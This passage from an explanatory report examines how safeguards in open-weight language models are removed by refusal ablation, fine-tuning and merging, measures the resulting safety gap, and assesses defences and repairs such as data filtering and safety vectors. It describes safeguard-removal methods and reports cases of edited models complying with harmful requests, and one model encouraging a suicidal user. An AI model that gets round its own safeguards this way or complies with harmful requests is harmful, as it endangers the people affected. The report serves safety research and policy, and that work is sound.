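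The same study included three larger models from other developers. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, lost more refusal than GLM-4, with 9 billion, another sign that size alone offers little protection. Qwen3, with 14 billion, lost none. Its refusal may be robust, or this particular edit may have failed, as with Gemma 4. The study used only 50 harmful prompts per model and one editing procedure, which isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. It does show that changing the training data can alter the result of an edit at a fixed model size, at least in a model far smaller than those most people use.

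### Side effects

Removing refusal usually has little effect on standard test scores. In the largest model of each family that Arditi and colleagues edited, scores on general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models learn to refuse.

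In Young's main runs, the average score on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and coding changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points, but one edited OLMo 2 model lost 13.2 points on a coding test. Nearly all the edited models also refused fewer harmless requests, which some users would consider an improvement.

An engineer would like a quick way to spot the damaging edits. The search software uses a measure called first-token KL divergence, which compares the original and edited models' probabilities for the first token of a response:

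KL = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) is the original model's probability for token t, q(t) is the edited model's, and the sum covers every possible token. The result is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Young averaged it over 100 harmless prompts and accepted only edits that scored 0.1 or less.

The cap did not prevent serious damage. Across 56 edited models, the capped measure had almost no correlation with the change in test scores (−0.03). The two largest losses came from the method that Young had adjusted for normalisation, and both edits were within the cap. Gemma 4 lost 21.4 points on average, with a loss of 53.0 on one coding test, and OLMo 2 lost 8.1 on average.

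In a coding task, for example, both models may begin an answer with the same word, giving a divergence near zero, even if the edited model's program doesn't run. Young also measured how much less probability the edited model gives each word of the original model's full answer. This measure's correlation with the change in test scores was −0.48, so it gives some warning of damage but can't replace testing the model's abilities directly.

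### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so they have more opportunities to decide whether to refuse. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025, revised 2026) studied four such models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, generating several chains of thought for each prompt and several answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed much more than answers to the same prompt in general, so the reasoning helps determine whether the model refuses. In one model, the first sentence of the chain often determined whether it would refuse, while in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B the decision formed more gradually.

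Removing a refusal direction made all four models comply with more harmful requests, but less reliably than in earlier chat models. Yamaguchi and colleagues scored compliance from 0 to 1 on 24 prompts that every model normally refused. They computed the direction in two ways, from different parts of the text. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the average score was 0.89 after removing one direction and 0.29 after removing the other. The two directions generally had little in common, which suggests that more than one direction contributes to refusal in these models.

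The side effects were also larger. On three difficult reasoning tests, most scores fell, typically by 5% to 30% of their original value. In GPT-OSS-20B, one version of the edit raised the share of unfinished responses from 2% to 40%, partly because the chain of thought looped endlessly or became gibberish.

The tests were much harder than those Arditi and colleagues used on older chat models, so they may have revealed damage that easier tests miss. Another possible explanation is that reasoning makes refusal harder to separate from a model's other abilities. Running the same tests on an edited model with its reasoning switched on and off would help distinguish the two explanations.

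Young switched reasoning off for every model, including the newer Qwen models, which reason by default. The release-pair results therefore don't show how much refusal those models would keep, or how much ability they would lose, in normal use with reasoning on.

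## What do these edits mean for the safety of open-weight models?

Removing a model's safeguards can do more harm when the model is more capable, even if the edit is equally easy on every model. This roughly describes open-weight models today. Researchers have removed safeguards from models of every size they have tested, newer releases show no consistent resistance to refusal ablation, and the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones. The most durable defence so far is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, but this doesn't stop a model from using information that someone supplies in the prompt.

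A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, ban users and withdraw the model. It loses these options once the weights are public. Hadley notes in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) that nobody can recall a published file. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users will lack the skill or the motive to remove safeguards, but highly motivated people who mean harm are a concern. These people may also be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

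### Measuring the safety gap

The safety gap is the difference in usable dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap in Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. This required measuring how much dangerous knowledge each model had and how often it would output that knowledge.

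They estimated knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of harmless questions whose answers draw on the same expertise as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. As the model's answer, they took whichever of the four letters it gave the highest probability, so a refusal could not hide what the model knew. To measure willingness, they had another language model write 1,111 harmful requests and used an automatic judge to count how many the tested model answered. They then multiplied the two results:

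effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The team removed safeguards by refusal ablation and by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. They also fine-tuned models on harmless data to see how much damage someone could do by accident.

In biology, accuracy rose from about 55% in the smallest Llama model to about 85% in the largest. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, but the edited models answered up to 95% of the dangerous requests, while the original models typically answered fewer than 5%.

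If accuracy a is the same before and after the edit, the gap is

gap = a × (c₁ − c₀)

where c₀ is the compliance rate before the edit and c₁ the rate after it. Suppose the edit raises compliance from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest Llama model. The gap is then 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.50 in the smallest and 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.77 in the largest. The edit has exactly the same effect on refusal in both, yet the gap is more than half as large again in the bigger model.

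The true growth in knowledge may be larger than the growth in these scores, because random guessing gets a quarter of the answers right. After a standard correction for guessing, the smallest model scores (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 40% and the largest scores 80%. But picking the right letter on a harmless question is much easier than guiding someone through a dangerous project, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure could overestimate what a model can contribute.

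With safeguards intact, the score stayed below 0.05 in most of the Llama models, so a developer who tested only the original models would have seen almost no increase in risk with size. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which complied with dangerous requests more often from the start. Higher initial compliance makes the gap smaller, so a small gap can mean either that the safeguards are hard to remove or that there were few to begin with.

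Refusal ablation also did less damage than fine-tuning. On harmless trivia questions, the fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals, though the loss was smaller in larger models. The refusal-ablated models answered about as well as before. (Young's damaged Gemma 4 shows that this is not true of every such edit.)

The gap widened with size in both model families, but neither family had any special protection against tampering. The team's software could not ablate refusals in the 405-billion-parameter Llama, so the result for that model comes from fine-tuning alone. WMDP is mainly a test of knowledge, and Li found that recall of obscure facts depends on a model's size and hardly at all on its release date. The gap in biology might therefore grow with size but not between generations of the same size. Hacking depends more on reasoning and coding,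 which improve between generations, so the gap there would probably grow with both size and generation.

### What evaluators have measured since

As a test before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as described in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025). This was more demanding than a test that only removed refusals, because the training could also add skills. The resulting model still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk threshold. METR (2025), an independent evaluation group, reviewed the method but did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

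Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) reports that the models had no tamper-resistant safeguards. The argument that they were safe to release therefore depended mostly on their limited capabilities, and that kind of argument gets weaker as models become more capable.

Published tests of stronger open models have mostly left the safeguards in place. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in July 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) says it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June, and about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. CAISI did not test a version with refusals removed, and it describes its misuse results as a lower bound.

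For some hacking tasks, removing refusals would have made little difference. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that required it to develop working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). When c₀ is already 100%, the safety gap is zero and the danger depends only on what the model can do. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than other Chinese models but many more than American ones, so there were still some refusals for an edit to remove.

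The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. Differences in wording may partly explain why CAISI recorded more refusals, since the cyber requests that GLM-5.2 refused in CAISI's tests stated a harmful purpose outright.

Later open models are more capable still. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32% in a joint British and American government assessment of hacking ability, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. But it failed to run arbitrary code in any of 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the strongest comparison models succeeded in an average of 20.

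In August, Z.ai said it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and would use the time to test and strengthen its safety controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of findings, reports that by October the released model could use Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

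### Attacks that retrain the model

A model that resisted every training-free edit could still lose its safeguards after a small amount of training. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine attacks. Eight of these fine-tune the model, and the ninth searches for a disturbance to its internal representations. The paper did not test refusal ablation.

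The team tried 40 settings for each attack on each model. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness, and kept the most harmful result for which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model had at least one attack that scored above 0.74. Among the models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with no added defence, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90.

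The limit on lost ability matters because an edited model can comply with harmful requests but no longer be capable of giving useful help. Without the limit, the version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

Larger models were no more resistant in preliminary tests. One form of harmful fine-tuning scored 0.81 on Qwen3-8B and 0.86 on Qwen3-32B, and 0.83 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model and 0.93 on the 70-billion-parameter one. A second attack scored 0.89 on Qwen3-8B and 0.88 on Qwen3-32B. These tests covered only two large models, with one or two attacks on each, so they are weak evidence about how size affects resistance.

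A higher score doesn't necessarily mean the safeguards were easier to remove, because the score also rewards better answers. After tampering, Llama 3 chat models tended to score higher than the base models they came from, even though both kinds refused about equally often. Hossain and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the quality of the chat models' answers. The higher scores of the 32- and 70-billion-parameter models could have the same cause. If so, their safeguards were just as easy to remove as those of the lower-scoring models, but removing them had greater consequences.

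Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safeguards, with little loss of ability. A company that fine-tunes an open model for customer service could therefore unintentionally make it less safe before offering it to the public.

### Training a model to keep its safeguards

One defence is to lower c₁, the compliance that remains after tampering. Tamper-resistant training does this by simulating attacks during training. TAR, one of the best-known methods, repeatedly simulates harmful fine-tuning and adjusts the original weights so that the model still refuses afterwards.

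These methods have mostly failed when other researchers tested them. Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three models of about 8 billion parameters. With four of the defences, average harmfulness after an attack stayed within 0.04 of the undefended level on both chat models. Two others left the Llama models barely usable, reducing MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, and attackers could still make these models harmful. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

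A TAR model released by the method's inventors did somewhat better, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12. But it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from ignoring the requested answer format, and the rest from wrong answers.

The choice of attack explains much of the disagreement between inventors and independent testers. When Hossain and colleagues limited an attack to 64 training steps, with only 2% harmful data, and tuned a defence called Booster against it, the harmfulness score for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. The same defence was largely ineffective against full-strength fine-tuning. Such methods may therefore protect against accidents and half-hearted attempts, but not against a determined attacker, who would train for more than 64 steps.

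In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) got past several fine-tuning defences with simpler attacks that require no training. They also proposed their own defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). At each training step, ART finds the refusal direction, deletes it from a copy of the model, and changes the original so that the edited copy becomes worse at producing harmful text. They tested ART on Llama 3.1 8B, both by itself and combined with TAR.

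| Defence | Harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning | After refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 99% |
| TAR | 50% | 83% |
| ART | 77% | 65% |
| TAR and ART | 43% | 67% |

Each method helps mainly against the kind of attack it simulates during training. ART did nothing against fine-tuning, and even the combination failed against refusal ablation two times in three. In a smaller Gemma model, ART also raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%. A model trained with ReFAT, a different defence that simulates refusal ablation, was among the 21 that Hossain and colleagues tested, and for it too, at least one attack scored above 0.74.

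Kuo and colleagues see a common weakness in these defences, which suppress harmful answers without removing the knowledge behind them. The defender has to anticipate every way around the suppression, because an attacker needs to find only one.

### Leaving the knowledge out

The other approach lowers a, what the model knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about biological threats. A list of keywords first flagged suspicious documents. In one version, a small classifier then reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and put back the harmless ones. The stricter version discarded everything the list flagged, which was about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

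The filtered models performed about as well as the ordinary ones on general tests but much worse on questions about biological threats. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas attackers could typically undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not undo the effect of filtering, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

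Refusal ablation should not help against this kind of safeguard, since deleting a refusal direction cannot supply missing facts. The experiment did not test this directly, because the models had no chat training and so no refusals to ablate. The team did try attacks on the activations, which worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed when the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attacks helped the models exploit patterns in the multiple-choice format rather than restoring real knowledge.

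Ten thousand steps is not much training in absolute terms, and someone who can run a hundred can usually run more. Good training data may be harder to get. The team took the text for its attacks from the WMDP project, whose datasets and tests reportedly cost more than $200,000, even though the material is fairly harmless. Collecting truly dangerous instructions would probably take rarer expertise.

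The more serious weakness is that a model can look up information that was filtered out of its training data. The filtered models did well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences resisted fine-tuning and supplied text used together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can easily find the information, a person could find it without the model. This is less reassuring if the hard part is combining many sources or correcting mistakes, which more capable models do better.

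Nobody yet knows how well filtering works as models grow, because this experiment used a single model size and O'Brien and colleagues list scaling as future work. Larger models might infer missing facts from related material that the filter leaves in, though this is speculation.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviour. The team tested models from another project that had filtered toxic and generally harmful text out of the training data, and found that the models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour. The team suggests that specialised scientific facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a tendency such as toxicity needs no precise knowledge. Hacking will probably be hard to filter too, because much of the relevant skill is ordinary programming, which developers want their models to have.

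### How far behind are open models?

If safeguards on open models don't last, the delay between a dangerous ability appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open one becomes important. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes this delay as time for defenders to prepare.

Estimates made in 2026 mostly put open models four to seven months behind closed ones. In May, Epoch AI estimated a gap of four months in overall capability. In October, it estimated a gap of six to seven months in hacking, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model.

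The gap in hacking ability between open and closed models may have narrowed since 2025. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It warns that the new figure doesn't show whether open models will match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

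Public benchmarks may also understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that they trail by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on private ones. One possible reason is that developers can train towards public benchmarks, deliberately or not.

All these comparisons measure what models can do, not what a malicious user can get from them. According to The Next Web, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark, while GLM-5.2 refused nothing. GLM-5.2 might therefore already be more useful to a malicious user, even though it is the weaker model. Researchers have also found hundreds of prompts that get past the safeguards of two closed models. But a company can patch a model it hosts, while it cannot remove a flaw from every copy of weights it has published.

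### Who answers for an edited model?

European rules on modified models largely don't cover training-free edits. The EU's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose models. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies such a model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

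A rough calculation shows how far below this threshold refusal ablation falls. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running a model takes about two. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, training takes

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations

and a third of that is 2.8 × 10²². Suppose an editor tests 100 possible edits on 1,000 responses each, at 200 tokens per response. That is 20 million tokens, which takes

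2 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁷) = 2.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

The whole search uses 100,000 times less computation than the threshold. Averaging two models' weights takes less still.

The Commission describes the threshold as indicative, which leaves some room for judgement. A company that retrains a model heavily would exceed it. Computation is a reasonable guide to how much new ability a modification adds, but a poor one to how much safety it removes. A rule based on the edited model's behaviour would suit these edits better, but regulators would have to test the many edited copies that people upload, often anonymously.

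The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models for hacking risk covers some closed models but not yet open ones, according to The Next Web. The best time to deal with a dangerous edit is before the developer releases the weights, when it can remove the safeguards itself, measure what the model can do without them, and still decide not to publish.

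## Can the same edits repair a model's safety after release?

Weight arithmetic can restore most of the refusals that a small model loses through fine-tuning, and steering has reduced harmful responses in a 70-billion-parameter model. A company that hosts a model can apply such a repair, test it and withdraw it if it causes problems. Once the weights are public, a repair reaches only the people who choose to install it, and it may work differently in every fine-tuned copy.

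### Safety vectors

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, fine-tuned Llama 2-7B-Chat separately on coding, mathematics, and general instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English. The original model gave unsafe answers to about 2% of 550 harmful questions. That share rose to an average of 34% after lightweight fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, and 22% after fine-tuning of the whole model.

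To repair these models, the team first made a deliberately unsafe copy of the original by training it on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. Subtracting the copy from the original gave a safety vector:

s = θ_safe − θ_unsafe

They then added half of this vector to each fine-tuned model:

θ′ = θ_tuned + 0.5 s

The vector s is the task vector for giving harmful answers with its sign reversed, so adding s is the same as subtracting that task vector. Ilharco and colleagues subtracted a task vector for toxicity in the same way. The difference between a chat model and its base would not have worked as well, because chat training teaches helpfulness along with safety.

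The repair cut unsafe answers from 34% to 13% in the lightly fine-tuned models and from 22% to 5% in the others. Scores on the tasks taught by fine-tuning fell by at most 1.3 points. The 100 training questions came from the same set of 550, which inflates the safety results, but the repair also cut unsafe answers on a separate set of questions about other topics, from 18% to 6% in the lightly fine-tuned models and from 11% to 2% in the others. It was less complete in Vietnamese, where the lightly fine-tuned models still gave unsafe answers to 27% of the questions, compared with 10% for the original model.

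A related method, contrastive weight steering, uses two fine-tuned copies of the model. One learns the wanted behaviour, the other learns its opposite, and the editor subtracts the second copy's weights from the first's. This cancels out changes that both copies share, such as adapting to the format of the training examples.

### Damage to other abilities

Safety vectors did much more damage to a newer model. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on three tasks, with some harmful examples mixed into the training data. They then compared a plain safety vector with a filtered one they designed. All scores run from 0 to 1.

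| Model and task | Task score before repair | Plain vector | Filtered vector | Harmful requests refused before repair | Plain vector | Filtered vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, news topics | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Qwen, question topics | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Qwen, medical answers | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Llama, news topics | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
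| Llama, question topics | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Llama, medical answers | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

In the worst case, which was sorting questions by topic, the plain vector cut Llama's accuracy by more than half, and the model still answered two-thirds of the harmful requests.

Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that a safety vector also contains changes that have nothing to do with safety. To filter them out, they ran 128 harmful questions with refusals through the original model and found the directions in which each layer's outputs varied most. They kept only the part of the safety vector that lies along those directions:

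θ′ = θ_tuned + α P s

Here P is the projection that keeps the chosen directions, and α is the strength. Refusal ablation instead deletes the chosen direction.

The filtered vector did well on every task in the table. However, the table counts only refusals of harmful requests, so it would not directly show whether a model had become too cautious about harmless ones.

Merging with a safer model can cause the same kind of damage. Zhou and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safeguards) and merged it with the original using DARE. Refusals on one set of harmful requests rose from 87% to 98%, but scores fell from 82 to 46 on a test of following instructions and from 68 to 20 on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The safer copy had already lost these abilities in training, and most of the loss carried over to the merged model. Filtering the change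 before adding it gave the same refusal rate with no loss on either test.

### Merging back towards the base model

People also merge models for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged each instruction-tuned model with its base model to reduce the overconfidence that instruction tuning causes. They measured safety with ToxiGen, a hate-speech test on which higher scores are safer, and hazardous knowledge with WMDP.

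| Share of the instruction-tuned model | Gemma 3 12B: toxicity safety | Hazardous knowledge | Qwen2.5 7B: toxicity safety | Hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0% (base model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |

Hazardous knowledge stayed roughly flat, but toxicity safety fell abruptly. Mixing 10% of the base model into Gemma lowered its toxicity safety score from 86.4 to 58.2, whereas a drop in proportion to the mix would have left it at about 82. The same merge followed instructions almost as well as before (76.2, down from 77.1) and did slightly better on general knowledge (41.4, up from 39.8), so a developer who checked only those two scores would have thought the merge was an improvement.

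The toxicity result needs a second test, though. Gemma's score was 43.2 or 43.3 for every mix in which the instruction-tuned model made up half or less, which suggests that Gemma gave nearly the same answers in all of them. If so, the score may be a poor measure of how toxic Gemma's own writing would be.

Hu and colleagues argue that these merges add no new risk because the base model is already public and sets a "safety floor". Their own figures don't quite support this, since most of the Qwen merges scored slightly worse than the base on both tests. The argument also leaves out how useful a model is for causing harm, which neither test measures. A merge can combine a base model's weaker safeguards with an instruction-tuned model's ability to follow requests, which could make it more useful for causing harm than either parent.

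In Gemma 3, the accuracy gain from this kind of merging grew with model size, to more than four points over the instruction-tuned model at 12 and 27 billion parameters. The safety tests covered only one size in each family, so they don't show whether the loss of safety also grows.

### Repairs while the model runs

Steering can also repair a model, for example with persona vectors, which target character traits. An editor describes a trait, prompts the model to show it and then to avoid it, and makes a steering vector from the two sets of responses. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, did this for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b.

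Steering had the largest effect on traits that training discourages, such as exaggeration, flattery and making things up. It barely changed patience or ethical conduct, which both models already showed strongly. Adding more of a good trait can therefore do little to repair a model. Subtracting a bad trait might work better, but Zeng and colleagues did not test that systematically.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, took a different approach and limited how far a model could drift from its usual character. They took a model's mean activation on ordinary responses and subtracted its mean activation when playing other characters, such as ghosts and bards. The result is a direction v that points towards the normal assistant. While the model runs, their method, activation capping, applies

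x′ = x − min(v · x − τ, 0) v

where v has length one and τ is the lowest position along v that the method allows. With τ = 5, an activation at position 3 moves up to 5, and an activation at 7 stays where it is. Ordinary steering would have pushed both.

The team tried many combinations of layers and thresholds. The best ones capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen3-32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They reduced harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four capability tests. The team used the same kinds of test to choose the settings, so results on new prompts may be somewhat worse. In a simulated conversation with a suicidal user, the uncapped Llama eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts, while the capped version identified them as signs of serious distress.

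An editor can also combine weight and activation edits. *Safety Arithmetic* (2024) reports that harmful prompts from one test succeeded against Llama 2 in 42% of attempts before any repair, 25% after a task-vector edit and 12% after the combined method.

Unlike a constant steering vector, capping can't be saved as a bias, because whether it acts depends on the input. Anyone running a downloaded model would have to add capping to their own software. *Steer2Edit* (2026) puts other kinds of steering into the weights by converting a steering vector into small edits to individual attention heads and neurons.

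### A fix applied to someone else's copy

Suppose a developer computes a fix v on its original model, θ₀. A hospital has already downloaded that model and fine-tuned it, changing the weights by u. Let f be the score that the model gives to refusing a harmful request. The expansion used earlier for merging gives the effect of the fix on the hospital's copy:

f(θ₀ + u + v) − f(θ₀ + u) ≈ [f(θ₀ + v) − f(θ₀)] + uᵀHv

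The bracketed part is the improvement the developer measured on the original. The cross term, uᵀHv, determines whether the hospital gets the same improvement.

In the toy model whose output is a × b, both weights start at 1, and the fix adds 0.1 to a, which raises the output by 0.1. If the hospital's training has lowered b to 0.5, the same fix raises the output by only 0.05. If training has moved b to −1, the fix lowers the output by 0.1 and makes the problem worse.

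The size of the cross term has a limit:

|uᵀHv| ≤ M ‖u‖ ‖v‖

where M limits how sharply f can curve. Doubling the hospital's change to the weights doubles the worst case, and so does doubling the strength of the fix. The same equations apply if f measures the hospital's own task, such as summarising patient notes, so a fix could restore refusals and still spoil the work for which the hospital trained the model. The developer can't calculate either cross term without the hospital's weights.

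The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. One safety vector removed between 55% and 71% of the unsafe answers in each of Bhardwaj and colleagues' five lightly tuned models, which suggests modest cross terms. Zhou and colleagues' plain vectors varied much more in their effects across copies of Llama 3.1 8B. But the researchers did not measure the cross term, and differences in how they trained the copies may also have contributed to the variation.

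The hospital would therefore have to repeat the developer's safety tests on its own copy of the model, in the languages its staff use. It should also check that the model still does its main job and still answers harmless medical questions, which can resemble harmful ones.

If the hospital trains the model again later, it has to repeat the tests. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) saved edits in the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then trained the models further. One edit, refusal ablation, is the opposite of a safety repair, and it cut refusals of harmful prompts from 90% to 6%. Fine-tuning on a general dataset brought refusals back up to 61%, although only about one example in a thousand was a refusal. Reinforcement learning, which pushed less directly towards refusing, left the rate at 7%.

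Fine-tuning had reversed less than 1% of the change to the weights, but the models now refused through a different mechanism. Checking that a fix is still in the weights therefore doesn't confirm that it still works.

Llama 3 8B kept about half of the edit's effect after fine-tuning, while SOLAR 10.7B kept none. Glass and colleagues did not test a safety repair, but fine-tuning could weaken one that adds refusals, because ordinary fine-tuning data consists mostly of helpful answers.

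### Another size or the next release

A developer can't add a weight fix made for one model to a model of another size, because the two models have different numbers of weights. The developer has to repeat the whole procedure on the new model.

If the next release is the same size, the result depends on how the developer made it. If the developer continued training the old model, the new one is like a fine-tuned copy with a large u, and the cross term again determines whether the fix works. Hu and colleagues describe Param∆, an existing method that adds an entire instruction-tuning task vector to a newer version of the base model, but they did not test it.

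If the developer trained the new model from scratch, a weight fix made for the old model will probably be useless. Song and Zheng explain that reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. Two models can therefore do the same thing with their units in different orders. If one unit in the old model helps with refusals and the next helps with spelling, and their positions are swapped in the new model, a fix meant for refusals would change spelling instead.

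A steering vector extracted from one model can work in a closely related one. Zeng and colleagues could not extract a vector for "evil" from gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to produce the examples they needed. They extracted one from a fine-tuned version with weaker safeguards, and it worked in the original model.

The procedure for repairing a model transfers between unrelated models better than the vector itself does. Lu and colleagues found that roles had very similar positions along the main direction separating ordinary assistants from fantastical characters in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, with correlations above 0.92. They still had to compute the direction separately for each model and search for the best layers to cap in each of the two models they repaired.

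### Several fixes at once

Each new fix can interact with every earlier one. With n fixes there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each with its own cross term. Ten fixes make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so testing every pair soon becomes impractical.

Two steering vectors that each work alone can fail when combined. Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B by steering towards both traits at full strength. In 64 pairs, both traits came through nearly as strongly as they did alone. In 67, one trait dominated, and in the other 40, both became much weaker. All 40 were among the 120 pairs in which the model showed neither trait strongly by default, a failure rate of one third. Weaker steering might have combined better, and suppressing two bad traits may not work like amplifying them.

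Work on editing facts is more encouraging. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) describes a method called MEMIT that changes thousands of facts in a model at once. However, a fact such as someone's birthplace matters to few prompts, while a change to refusal can affect any conversation. Researchers who edit facts count an edit as successful only if it leaves everything else intact, which they check with control questions on unrelated topics. A developer who adds a tenth safety fix would need control questions to check that the previous nine still work.

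One fix can also erase part of another. A projection removes everything along its direction, including whatever an earlier fix put there, whereas adding two fixed vectors to the weights gives the same result in either order. A developer who keeps the original weights can avoid some of these problems by computing one combined fix from scratch each time and testing it as a single edit. But earlier edits do not always prevent a repair. *Safety Arithmetic* reports that its combined method cut the success rate of harmful prompts to between 1% and 7% in models that earlier edits had unintentionally made less safe.

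### Hosted and downloaded models

A company that hosts a model can try a fix on a small share of requests, compare the results and restore the old weights if something breaks. If customers fine-tune the model on the company's servers, the company also has the fine-tuned weights and can test the fix on each copy. Glass and colleagues recommend testing behaviour again after every round of fine-tuning. Where possible, they prefer steering at run time to saving the edit in the weights, because the provider can recompute the steering vector for the newly trained model.

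Nobody can recall downloaded weights or the merges and fine-tuned versions people have made from them. Someone who removed the safeguards on purpose has no reason to install a repair.

Publishing a safety vector even gives away the unsafe model used to make it, because

θ_safe − s = θ_unsafe

Keeping the vector private doesn't help if the developer publishes the original model with the fix added. Anyone can subtract the old weights from the new ones to recover the change, then apply it in reverse. This adds little danger when refusal ablation is already easy, but a published repair of this kind offers no protection against deliberate tampering.

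Adding a safety vector can still help people who weakened their model's safety by accident. A firm that has fine-tuned an open model for customer service could add one in minutes, at a much lower cost than repeating the safety training.

### How much evidence would be enough?

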